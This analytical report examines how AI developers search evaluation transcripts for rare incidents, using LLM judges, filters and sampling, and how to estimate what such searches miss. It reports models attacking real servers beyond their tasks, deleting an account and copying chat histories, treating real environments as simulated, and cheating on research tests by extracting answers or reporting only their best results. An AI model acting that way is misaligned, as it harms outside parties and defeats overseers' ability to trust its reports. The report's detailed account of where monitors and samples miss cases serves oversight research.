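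Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the flagged transcripts by hand, using one rubric per benchmark. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.87 for 49 flags from AssistantBench, 1.00 for 31 from CORE-Bench and 0.94 for 36 from TAU-bench, the customer-service test. (Their text lists SciCode as the third benchmark in this check, but their table lists TAU-bench.) They did not measure recall, so it is unknown how many cases were missed. They explain that false flags are much easier to verify than misses when transcripts are long and complex.

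Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using a judge only moves the problem, since someone must then evaluate the judge. They reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader, because looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is plausible and consistent with the precision figures, but it is less reassuring when the judge and the agent are closely related, as when Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. That evidence is about grading, and it is unclear whether the same tendency would cause a model to overlook an attack, but a judge from another developer would be a useful check.

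The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a judge. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, although its environment contained clear evidence that it was not. A judge whose rubric asks whether the model knowingly attacked a real system might clear this run. It is safer to base the verdict on the commands and the responses to them, and to assess the model's stated beliefs separately.

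### What it costs to judge everything

The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. At GPT-5's September 2025 price of $1.25 per million input tokens, having it read an average run as a judge would have cost about 14 cents. Reading all the runs once would have cost roughly $3,100, or 8% of the cost of producing them. This supports a claim by Kirgis and colleagues that log analysis is cheaper than running more evaluations.

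Anthropic's collection of 481 million transcripts was about 22,000 times larger. The table shows the estimated cost of processing all of them, and of processing only the 1.9% that the filter flagged, with each of three models. The estimates assume the same average transcript length and use list prices from September 2025.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Cost per transcript | All 481 million | The 9.2 million flagged |
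|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | 1.2 cents | $5.5 million | $0.1 million |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | 14 cents | $69 million | $1.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15.00 | $1.73 | $830 million | $16 million |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the filter would save about $68 million. The filter would cost very little to run. At four characters per token, the whole set would be about 220 terabytes of text, which one processor core could check in about 600 hours at 100 megabytes per second.

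These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic spent. A developer does not pay list prices for its own model, and its transcripts may be much shorter or longer than those on the leaderboard. The costs also cover only one reading of each transcript, so using three judges or three versions of the rubric would triple them. Filtering saves money, but no judge reads the other 471.8 million transcripts, so any incident the filter missed remains undetected.

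### Runs that are too long to read in one piece

Some runs are far longer than the average of 115,000 tokens. Pilditch and colleagues tested Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7, with 79 helper agents, tried to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. GPT-5 could read it all for about $16, but most models cannot take that much text in a single request, and judges tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. Searchers therefore divide long transcripts into pieces. A judge that sees only one piece can make a different error, because the permitted target may appear in the first message and the attack 1,800 actions later. Each piece needs a copy of the task's rules, or the judge cannot tell what was out of bounds.

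Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues built on top of Inspect Scout, uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract facts recorded in the log, such as token counts and messages from a human operator, without calling a language model. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Transect places the results on one timeline with links to the transcript, so a reviewer who sees an odd label can read the passage it refers to.

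In the test, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, which took 2,900 judgements for one set of labels. All five labels matched for 474 outputs, or 81.7%. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement does not make a label correct, since a model can make the same mistake five times. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may rarely have formed any, or the judge may have overlooked them because it had to choose one main label per output. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The same caution would apply to an output that was mostly routine work but included one request to a stranger's server.

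Shortening long runs to save money can also hide the relevant evidence. By default, Transect's built-in scanner for dividing a run into phases gives the judge at most 300 characters of each message and 300 of the accompanying reasoning, plus the tool names. If a model attacked a server through the command line, the judge could see that it had used the command line but might not see what it typed. In their test, Pilditch and colleagues used custom scanners that supplied the full text and commands, as anyone searching for attacks would have to do.

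### Confirming, merging and grading

People have to confirm what the judges flag, so the number of flags must be small enough for them to check. If a judge wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 9.2 million harmless transcripts, people would have 9,200 to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, the work would take that person more than eight years. Message numbers shorten the task considerably. CAISI also stored its reviewers' decisions to reuse in testing later versions of its scanner.

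A human reviewer who reads the judge's explanation first may adopt it, so Dubois and colleagues recommend that people validating the scanner label transcripts without seeing its verdict. They also recommend several reviewers for questions that involve judgement. For an attack, the transcript may not be enough, and the reviewer may have to look up who owns an address or ask the affected organisation, especially if a fictional target has the same name as a real one.

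Reviewers must next decide which runs belong to the same event. They can compare targets, accounts, stolen passwords and times, which is easy for a handful of runs but difficult when agents leave material for one another. Pilditch and colleagues wrote a scanner that matched each file an agent had opened with the agent that had written it earlier, and found 922 such links across 131 separately logged sessions. Using rules and judges together, they could assign a purpose to only 364 of the links. A link shows that an agent opened a file another agent had written, but not that the file influenced what the agent opening it did next. Merging runs on weak links will make the count of incidents too low, while requiring proof of influence may make it too high.

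Severity grades take almost no effort to assign and can change the headline number. Anthropic's total of four, for example, leaves out less serious cases. Language models are not ideal graders, because their ratings sometimes cluster at particular values on a scale. Dubois and colleagues suggest defining every grade in words and splitting complicated ratings into simpler ones. For an attack, separate yes-or-no questions might ask whether the model got in, read private data, changed anything, and continued after recognising that the system was real. A reader who disagrees with the overall grade can still use the answers.

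### Searching without a fixed checklist

Filters and judges need a description of the behaviour before they start. Clustering does not, and agentic search needs only a loose one.

| Method | What the searchers supply | Main strength | Typical miss | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule filter | Exact patterns | Very cheap and repeatable | Anything in an unexpected form | A result for every transcript |
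| Language-model judge | A rubric with examples | Understands varied wording and context | Subtle cases, or details in long texts | A verdict for every transcript, with reasons if requested |
| Clustering | A choice of what to compare | Can reveal behaviour that nobody defined | Cases too rare to form a group | A group for each transcript |
| Agentic search | A question or goal | Quickly follows up unexpected clues | Anything outside the path it took | A log of queries and opened files |

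In clustering, a program groups transcripts by similarity. Often, a language model first summarises each transcript, and the program then turns the summaries into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and groups the ones that are close together. Anthropic has a system of this kind, Anthropic Insights, for conversations between users and Claude. To protect privacy, it outputs only descriptions of the groups and the number of conversations in each.

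Grouping similar transcripts is a good way to discover that thousands of runs share a problem nobody had considered. It is much less suited to finding six runs among 141,006. Those six would probably end up in a large group of ordinary capture-the-flag attempts, because most of their text looks like one, and a short description of the group would not mention them. Searchers can look for transcripts that fit no group well, but these often stand out for uninteresting reasons, such as a broken tool. A simpler way to catch behaviour the judge's rubric doesn't define is to add an "other" category and require an explanation whenever the judge uses it, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, though the judge still has to read each transcript.

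In agentic search, a language model receives a question and tools for querying the collection, and works more like a human investigator. It might search for public addresses, open a few of the results, notice an unfamiliar company name, search for that name, and find three more runs. Agentic search is fast because the model reads only a small part of the collection and can change its approach after each result. No one has to perfect a rubric first. Anthropic's July search was agentic and took about a day.

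An agentic search is faster, but it doesn't leave a clear record of what it missed. A fixed scan produces a result for every transcript, even if some results are wrong. An agentic search produces a log of queries and opened files, but a transcript in that log may have appeared only as a line in a list of results, or the model may have read only its beginning. Most transcripts will not have appeared in any results, and the log doesn't show whether a query excluded them for a good reason or the model never tried a query that would have found them. A second search with the same instructions may take a different route and miss different cases.

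Pilditch and colleagues warn that any analysis with language models gives the analyst so much freedom in choosing the judge, rubric and unit of analysis that a series of reasonable decisions can produce a finding nobody else can reproduce. They recommend keeping the transcripts, the selection of runs, the settings and the stored verdicts, so that others can at least re-examine the results. In an agentic search, the model makes many of these decisions as it goes along, so they are harder to reconstruct. A developer can still use an agentic search to find the most obvious cases and stop the tests that caused them, and then run a fixed scan over the complete list of transcripts.

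## How many incidents does a search miss, and how can that be measured?

A developer can only estimate how many cases its search missed, and the true total may be several times the number found.

### Where a case can be lost

A search can miss an incident because the run was not in the set searched, the log does not record the action or its effect, or the scanner processed the transcript but did not flag it. Each problem needs a different fix, and a better scanner helps only with the third.

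The July search missed Anthropic's fourth incident because the transcripts containing it were not in the set, and the reviewers did not know then that anything was missing. Researchers can also leave runs out deliberately. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect logs from four of their nine benchmarks, so their counts exclude whatever the agents did in the other five. They disclose this, so readers can allow for it.

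Gaps in a transcript are harder to notice, because it may record a command but not its later effects. Anthropic notes that it can be hard to determine from a transcript alone whether the model caused any harm. Rereading the transcript can't recover effects it didn't record, so the searcher needs another record, such as network logs or the victim's logs.

Scanners also pass transcripts they should have flagged. A monitor that Anthropic tested after the incidents would probably have missed one of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines in detail how such misses happen, using an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored every test conversation, and a separate automatic gate passed or failed it. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

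The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but all 220 passed the gate because it reacted only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks. Nobody had connected it to the judge's scores or notes. The judge's rubric had categories for customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, but none for mistakes in the cart or in confirming an order, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about such mistakes under brand voice.

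The test conversations over-represented the situations where this gate performed worst, and one analyst supplied the list of 23 defects, so the gate's recall of zero is not typical. But the same fault could easily occur in a search for attacks. A judge might return "no" to a question about cheating, with an explanation that includes the model's login to an unfamiliar server. Searching the explanations as well as the verdicts can catch such cases with little extra work.

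Human reviewers can also miss incidents that automated search has flagged. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false alarms.

The share of incidents a search finds is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If a search covers 95% of the relevant runs, the logs record 98% of the harmful actions in those runs, the scanner flags 90% of the recorded actions, and human reviewers confirm 95% of the true flags, then the search finds 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 80%, of all harmful actions. Recall is usually measured only on transcripts in the set, so it leaves out actions in runs the search didn't cover and actions the logs didn't record.

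### Why the number of flags reveals so little

When true cases are rare, even an accurate scanner's flags can be mostly false. Suppose the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search contained seven true cases, one more than the company found. A scanner with 95% recall and 99% specificity would flag 6.7 of the seven on average, along with 1% of the 140,999 harmless runs, or 1,410. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 0.5%. For half the flags to be correct, the scanner would need a specificity of about 99.995%.

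Reading all 1,417 flagged transcripts is manageable, since one person could do it in about six weeks at ten minutes each. The greater difficulty is that the number of flags barely depends on how many true cases the scanner catches. If the scanner's recall fell from 95% to 10%, the expected number of flags would fall only from 1,417 to 1,411. The number of false flags varies by about 73 in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect the change from the total.

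### Correcting the count for an imperfect scanner

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978, with medical screening in mind. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have applied it to language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, which are true cases that the judge catches and harmless items that it flags by mistake. If θ is the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity, the share of items flagged, p, is

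p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ).

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + s − 1) ÷ (r + s − 1).

The correction works well for common behaviour. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with 87.1% recall and 96.8% specificity. For pairs of AI reviewers, GPT-5.4 found similar criticisms about 20% of the time, and the correction leaves that figure almost unchanged because the missed matches and false matches happen to cancel. For pairs that included a human, the raw rates were about 5% to 8%, which the correction reduces to 2.1% and 5.7%. At the lower end, more than half of the apparent matches were therefore probably false.

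The correction is useless when the prevalence is far below the rate of false flags. In the example of 141,006 runs, the expected 1,417 flags give the right answer, seven cases. But chance could easily produce 1,380 flags, for which the formula gives minus 32 cases, or 1,454 flags, for which it gives 47.

A small error in the assumed specificity is even more damaging. If the true value were 99.1% instead of 99%, the same 1,417 flags would imply about 157 cases. If it were 98.9%, they would imply minus 143. The developer can only estimate specificity, by having people label a set of harmless transcripts and seeing how many the scanner flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in their formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

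Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r + s − 1)².

Here n is the number of transcripts scanned, m₀ the number of labelled harmless transcripts and m₁ the number of labelled true cases. When θ is close to zero, the m₁ term almost disappears and the m₀ term dominates. With 1,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the estimate of seven cases has a margin of error of about 930. Labelling more transcripts would narrow this margin, but even if the developer knew the scanner's recall and specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a margin of about 80 cases in either direction, more than ten times the estimate.

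*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of the judge's specificity depended on three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because r + s − 1 is then small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For a judge with 20% recall and 90% specificity, r + s − 1 is 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies every error in the numerator by ten. The scanner in the example avoids this problem, with a value of 0.94, but its estimate is still worthless because there are so few true cases.

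Anthropic faced a milder version of the same difficulty when it searched training logs for episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. It estimated the rate at about 0.025% of episodes. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 4,000 would produce that figure even if there were no true cases. Anthropic's staff read flagged outputs from the classifiers in its investigation but could not verify them all. The company advises more caution with absolute rates from a single classifier than with comparisons between conditions.

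In a search for rare incidents, people usually read every flag. If they remove all the false ones, the effective specificity is 100% and the formula becomes θ = p ÷ r, where p is now the share of confirmed cases and r is recall. Only recall still has to be estimated, but it can change the result a lot. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that reports defects in 10% of conversations and has a recall of about 20%. If none of its reports are false, the true rate is about 50%.

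When an automatic judge flags nothing, the formula has no count to scale up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero rate from such a judge cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is true when the judge's recall is unknown. If separate tests had shown that the judge catches most defects, a zero rate would be evidence that defects are rare, which is a good reason to measure recall before running the search.

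### Testing the scanner on known cases

The most direct test is to run the scanner on incidents that people have already confirmed and calculate the share it finds. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, for an estimated recall of 100%.

Four cases are too few to support that figure. If the scan's true recall were r, and each incident were an independent test, the chance of finding all four would be r⁴. This falls below 5% when r is below 0.47, so the lower limit on recall is about 47% at one-sided 95% confidence. In general, finding k out of k known cases gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/k). A developer would need to find 29 out of 29 known cases to put recall above 90%, and 59 out of 59 for 95%.

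If Anthropic counted the seven affected runs instead of the four incidents, seven out of seven would give a lower limit of 65%, but the result would not be stronger. Four of those runs attacked the same company in the same test, so a scanner that caught one would very likely catch the others.

The calculation also treats the known cases as a random sample of all cases, but an earlier search found them, and that search was more likely to find the obvious ones. The people who designed Anthropic's scan already knew about all four incidents, and its first stage looked for signs of internet access, which all four involved. If the designers had those incidents in mind, or adjusted the scan until it found them, then finding them again shows that the scan works on cases of this type but is very weak evidence about other types. Even the 47% limit would then be too high.

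A fairer test uses cases that the scanner's designers have not seen. One team can withhold cases from the team building the scanner, or a developer can use cases from elsewhere. Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so any other developer can check whether its scanner flags that run. A single success would rule out only a recall below 5%, but a failure would be worth knowing about. Cases from AISI, OpenAI and other organisations would make the test much stronger.

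Recall may also change when a search is repeated. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, a work on the software that lawyers use to find relevant documents, Cormack and Grossman distinguish the quality of a search method from its reliability, meaning how consistently it reaches an acceptable result. The distinction matters for agentic searches because they may take a different route each time. A developer can measure reliability by repeating the search with the same instructions and counting how often it finds each known case.

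### Planting cases

When there are too few real cases, the developer can make more and hide them among the transcripts. Recall is again the number found divided by the number planted. If the developer plants 60 cases and the search finds 57, the estimate is 95%, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 88%. This estimate is far more precise than one based on four real incidents, and its precision depends only on how many cases the developer is willing to make.

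One way to make test cases is to change the names, addresses, tools and order of events in a real incident. Another is to splice an attack into the transcript of an ordinary run. A third is to run a model in a sealed imitation of the internet and keep the transcripts in which it attacks something it should have left alone. Anthropic has built such imitations to study its incidents. In its replication of a misconfigured capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so 75 runs should give about 60 usable cases.

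The planted cases have to go through the whole search. If the developer sends them straight to the judge, the test misses any failure of the first filter, and if the human reviewers know which cases are planted, it also misses their mistakes. To test coverage, a developer could place one marked transcript in each team's archive and each outside evaluator's storage, then check whether they all appear in the set that the scanner reads. A marked transcript stored with the logs that Anthropic overlooked in July would have exposed the gap.

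People can only plant kinds of attack they have thought of, and a scanner is most likely to miss the kinds they haven't. Planted cases may also be easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the attack. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, a language model writes the messages from supposed humans, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way. A scanner could pick up on such clues without getting any better at recognising attacks. The measured recall therefore applies to cases like the planted ones, and is probably higher than the recall for real ones.

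### Reading a sample of what the scanner passed

Another approach is to draw transcripts at random from those the scanner did not flag and have people read them. Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software often predicts which of a company's documents are relevant, and the lawyers set the rest aside. As ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains, they then read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share of relevant ones in the sample approximates the share in the whole pile. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, and TAR is technology-assisted review.)

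If people read a sample of n unflagged transcripts and find x cases, the estimated number missed is x/n times the total number of unflagged transcripts. If they find none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Anthropic's first filter left 471.8 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 3,000 of these and found no cases, the upper limit would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would allow for up to about 472,000 missed cases. To rule out more than four missed cases with the same confidence, they would have to read about 213 million transcripts, or 45% of the total, and find none.

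ACEDS compares elusion tests with direct measurement of recall when it recommends them for collections with few relevant documents, so its advice need not conflict with this result. To measure recall directly, lawyers have to sample the whole collection until they have found enough relevant documents to test the software on. If 1% of documents are relevant, finding 300 of them takes a sample of about 30,000. An elusion test avoids that work. AI incidents are also much rarer than relevant documents in a collection like that, since seven cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 20,000. An elusion rate of 0.1% can be acceptable in a lawsuit, but a search for AI incidents with the same rate could have missed nearly all of them.

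A low elusion rate can mislead in legal work too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reading only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling those that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. Anthropic's scan could do the equivalent by sampling the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter flagged and Claude then reviewed. Claude judged almost all of these harmless, but every one contained some sign of internet access, so a missed attack is much more likely there than in the rest. If a sample of 3,000 contained no missed cases, it would put an upper limit of about 9,200 on the number in this group. That limit is still weak, but it is about 50 times tighter than a sample of the same size from the rest would give.

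Human readers also miss cases. If they recognise only half of those they read, the upper limits double, to about 944,000 and 18,400.

A search can also miss incidents by stopping too early. Deciding when to stop is a familiar problem in legal review. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) report that most stopping rules for one common form of software-assisted review have no valid statistical guarantee, and they propose rules based on random samples instead. An agentic search usually stops when the model decides that it has looked enough or has stopped finding new cases. But a model that keeps trying similar queries will stop finding new cases even if many remain.

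### Comparing two independent searches

Two searches of the same transcripts can provide an estimate of what both of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, make a second catch, and see what share of it carries a mark. If the first search finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases are in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

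N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Zhang and colleagues report numbers that can be used this way, although they did not do so themselves. Two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The first flagged 15 as defective, and the second flagged nine, eight of which the first had also flagged. This suggests that the first person's recall was 89%. If 15 is 89% of the defective conversations, there are about 16.9 in total. The two people flagged 16 different conversations between them, so the estimate is that both missed about one.

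The same reasoning gives the second person a recall of eight out of 15, or 53%. Zhang and colleagues checked the eight conversations where the two people disagreed and found that in seven, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed. So even careful people can miss many defects in short conversations about coffee, and transcripts of 30-hour cyberattacks are unlikely to be easier to check.

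The remaining disagreement was presumably a false flag, and the formula assumes there are none. Leaving it out reduces the estimate to between 15 and 16. The method also fails when the searches share no cases, because the formula then divides by zero.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the two searches miss cases independently. Suppose there are 20 true cases, ten easy and ten hard, and each search has a 90% chance of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Each search will find about ten cases, with about 8.2 in common, and the formula will estimate a total of about 12. This is about eight too low because both searches tend to miss the same cases. If neither search could find the hard cases, the estimate would be ten, and the close agreement between the searches would make it look very reliable.

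Two scanners built on the same language model, or two models using the same rubric, are therefore a poor combination. A transcript search and a search of network logs are a better one, since an action that looks innocent in the transcript may still leave a record of a connection to an unfamiliar address. Reports from victims would be better still, because they don't depend on the developer's records. In July, however, Anthropic could not compare its findings with such reports, because neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the break-in.

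Anthropic's own two main searches also can't be treated as a capture and a recapture, because they weren't independent. The July search found three incidents, and the wider scan found the same three and a fourth. The people who ran the wider scan knew what the July search had found, and the fourth incident was also known before the scan began. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, but this isn't evidence that the searches missed nothing, because the wider scan would have included the known incidents however many others it missed.

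The table shows which kinds of miss each method can reveal.

| Method | Estimate | Run left out of the set | Action missing from the log | Transcript passed by the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Recall = found again ÷ known | Only if the cases came from outside the search | Only if someone else recorded the action | Yes |
| Planted cases | Recall = found ÷ planted | Yes, if planted in the original archives | No | Yes |
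| Elusion test | Missed = rate in sample × unflagged transcripts | No | No | Yes |
| Two searches | Total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m | Yes, if each team lists the runs separately | Yes, if one search uses other records | Yes, except where both fail |

### A claim of good recall

Developers sometimes judge recall without any of these tests. In an announcement about using Claude to automate AI alignment research, Anthropic says it had learned that Claude could cheat in these experiments, for instance by extracting the test answers from a remote server or reporting only its best results. The company had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts for cheating by its research agents, and the model found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating.

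Its stated reason is that when Opus 4.8 misbehaves, it still tends to reveal this in its written reasoning. If so, the evidence of cheating is usually in the transcript, and a competent reader has a chance of finding it. But this does not show how often the monitor found it. The argument is also partly circular, because people who catch misbehaviour mostly by reading a model's reasoning will mostly know about the cases that appear there, and will tend to conclude that misbehaviour usually appears there. Anthropic adds that the argument might not hold for future models.

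Some of the 39 flags may also be false, since the announcement does not mention whether people confirmed them. If the monitor had a specificity of 99% and a recall of 90%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would reduce the estimate from 39 cases to about 26. The correction is usable here because cheating would be more common than false flags at that specificity. If the specificity were 97.6%, however, false flags alone could account for all 39.

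An elusion test would also be practical, because the monitor left only about 1,561 transcripts unflagged. If people read 300 of these at random and found no cheating, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 13 cases remained among all 1,561. If all 39 flags were correct, recall would be at least 39 out of 52, or 75%. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading would take 50 hours.

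## What can be learned from reading only a sample?

A random sample of transcripts is a good way to measure what models do often, but it will usually miss something that happened in only six of 141,006 runs. Until July 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on samples to check its evaluations.

### The chance of finding at least one case

Suppose a collection contains N runs, k of them show the behaviour, and people read n transcripts chosen at random. The sampling fraction is f = n/N. Each affected run has a chance f of being in the sample and a chance 1 − f of staying out. When k is small compared with N, the chance that all k stay out is very close to (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is

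P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For six affected runs and a sampling fraction of 0.2%, or 282 transcripts, the chance is 1.2%.

The exact version, which statisticians call the hypergeometric formula, allows for the fact that a sample never includes the same run twice:

P = 1 − (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

The difference between the two formulas matters in small collections. If two of ten transcripts show the behaviour and someone reads five, the first formula gives a 75% chance of reading at least one of the two. In the exact version, the first affected transcript has a 5/10 chance of going unread. If it does, it takes one of the five unread places, so the second has a 4/9 chance of going unread, and P is 1 − 5/10 × 4/9, or 78%. With 141,006 runs and six cases, the two formulas agree to within rounding.

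The table applies the formula to the six affected runs in Anthropic's July search, assuming that the reader recognises every case.

| Share read | Transcripts read | Chance of at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 282 | 1.2% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 1,410 | 5.9% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 35,252 | 82% | 4% |
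| 39.3% | 55,421 | 95% | 13% |
| 75% | 105,755 | 99.98% | 56% |

The last column is much lower because four of the six runs belonged to the Opus 4.7 incident. A sample of 39.3% has an 86% chance of including at least one of those four, but only a 39% chance of including the single Mythos 5 run, although the misalignment in that run is what concerns Anthropic most. Reading a sample can still reveal that a problem exists, and a developer that finds one affected run can then search the rest.

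Even so, reading 55,000 transcripts for an alarm would take one person more than five years at ten minutes each. A language model could do it for far less money, but then there is less reason to sample. At 14 cents per transcript, the earlier estimate for GPT-5, judging all 141,006 runs would cost about $20,000, and judging only 39% of them would save about $12,000. Sampling saves more if the runs are very long. At $16 each, the estimated price of reading a run of 13 million tokens, the full set would cost about $2.3 million.

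### Why common behaviour is easier to measure

Now suppose that a different behaviour occurs in 5% of the same runs, or about 7,050 of them. A sample of 282 transcripts would contain about 14 cases, and the chance of its containing none would be about one in two million. For a share p found in a random sample of n transcripts, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 5% and n = 282, the developer would learn that the behaviour occurs in between 2.5% and 7.5% of runs. Reading 1,410 transcripts would narrow the range to between 3.9% and 6.1%.

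The width of the interval depends on the size of the sample, not on the size of the collection. A random sample of 282 would therefore estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time about as precisely in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts as in its 141,006 runs. But if the collection doubled in size and still contained only six cases of a behaviour, the developer would have to read twice as many transcripts for the same chance of finding one.

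Unsanctioned actions are much easier to find when they are common. In AISI's tests of a single challenge with internet access, 10 of the 122 runs contained such actions, so reading 31 randomly chosen runs would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10.

Anthropic's study of training episodes includes a common behaviour and a rare one in the same data. The company used a classifier to look for mild biased reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint but argued its way around it. Late in Mythos 5's training, the classifier flagged about 2% of episodes. Of all flagged Mythos 5 episodes, 0.5% were categorised as "This isn't real", which suggests a rate of roughly one episode in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 episodes would give an overall rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points, but it would contain only one "This isn't real" episode on average, and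 37% of such samples would contain none.

### What Anthropic sampled

Anthropic's post of 31 August does not say what fraction of evaluation transcripts the company previously reviewed. More detailed figures are available for a different kind of monitoring, which covers how the company's own staff use Claude. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a condensed version of the description of this monitoring in Anthropic's August report, which covers events up to 15 July.

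| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6 | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other requests sent by software, with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
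| All traffic | Claude Opus 4.8 | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also examines everything the first one flags. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

The 0.2% sampling rate is a useful example of a low rate, but there is no good evidence that it applied to the runs in which the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that these incidents all happened in traffic sampled at that rate. However, the quoted description gives 0.2% as the rate for internal traffic, and the case that ai.rud.is names as the main reason for the higher rating took place in AISI's tests. Anthropic's own incidents occurred in Irregular's environments, and Anthropic wrote in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations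 above all".

These rates also apply to single completions or tool calls instead of whole runs, which makes a large difference for long attacks. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1,816 and lost access at about action 1,969, so the attack lasted roughly 154 actions. A monitor that examined a random 0.2% of all actions would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁴) of seeing at least one action from the attack. Sampling 0.2% of whole runs would give only a 0.2% chance of opening this run.

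When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the attack, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. At that rate, a 0.2% sample would have about a 14% chance of including at least one flagged action. If the other three runs contained attacks of the same length, the chance across all four would be about 46%. That is a good chance for a sample of one action in 500, although judging each action takes a lot of computation because the monitor also needs the earlier part of the run. The sample would probably miss the worst moment, when the model deleted a user's account and copied chat histories within two actions. A 0.2% sample has a 0.4% chance of including at least one of them.

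### Reading more where the risk is higher

A developer that has some idea where the cases are can do much better than a simple random sample. Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Risk-weighted sampling gives each run a chance of selection that depends on how risky it looks. Anthropic does this in its internal monitoring, where it examines 25% of potentially impactful tool calls and 0.2% of other tool use.

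Suppose that 2,000 (an invented number) of the 141,006 runs were cybersecurity tests built by outside companies, and that all six affected runs were among them. A reviewer who read those 2,000 would find all six, while one who read 2,000 chosen at random from the whole collection would have only an 8% chance of finding any.

The next table compares three ways of reading 2,000 transcripts, first assuming that all six cases are in the outside tests, then assuming that all six are elsewhere.

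| Plan | Chance of finding any case if all six are in the outside tests | Chance if all six are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from all runs | 8% | 8% |
| All 2,000 outside tests | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 outside tests and 1,000 others | 98% | 4% |

If the developer has guessed correctly, splitting the effort only slightly lowers its chance of finding something. If it has guessed wrongly, splitting the effort raises that chance from zero to 4%, so the developer will still probably find nothing.

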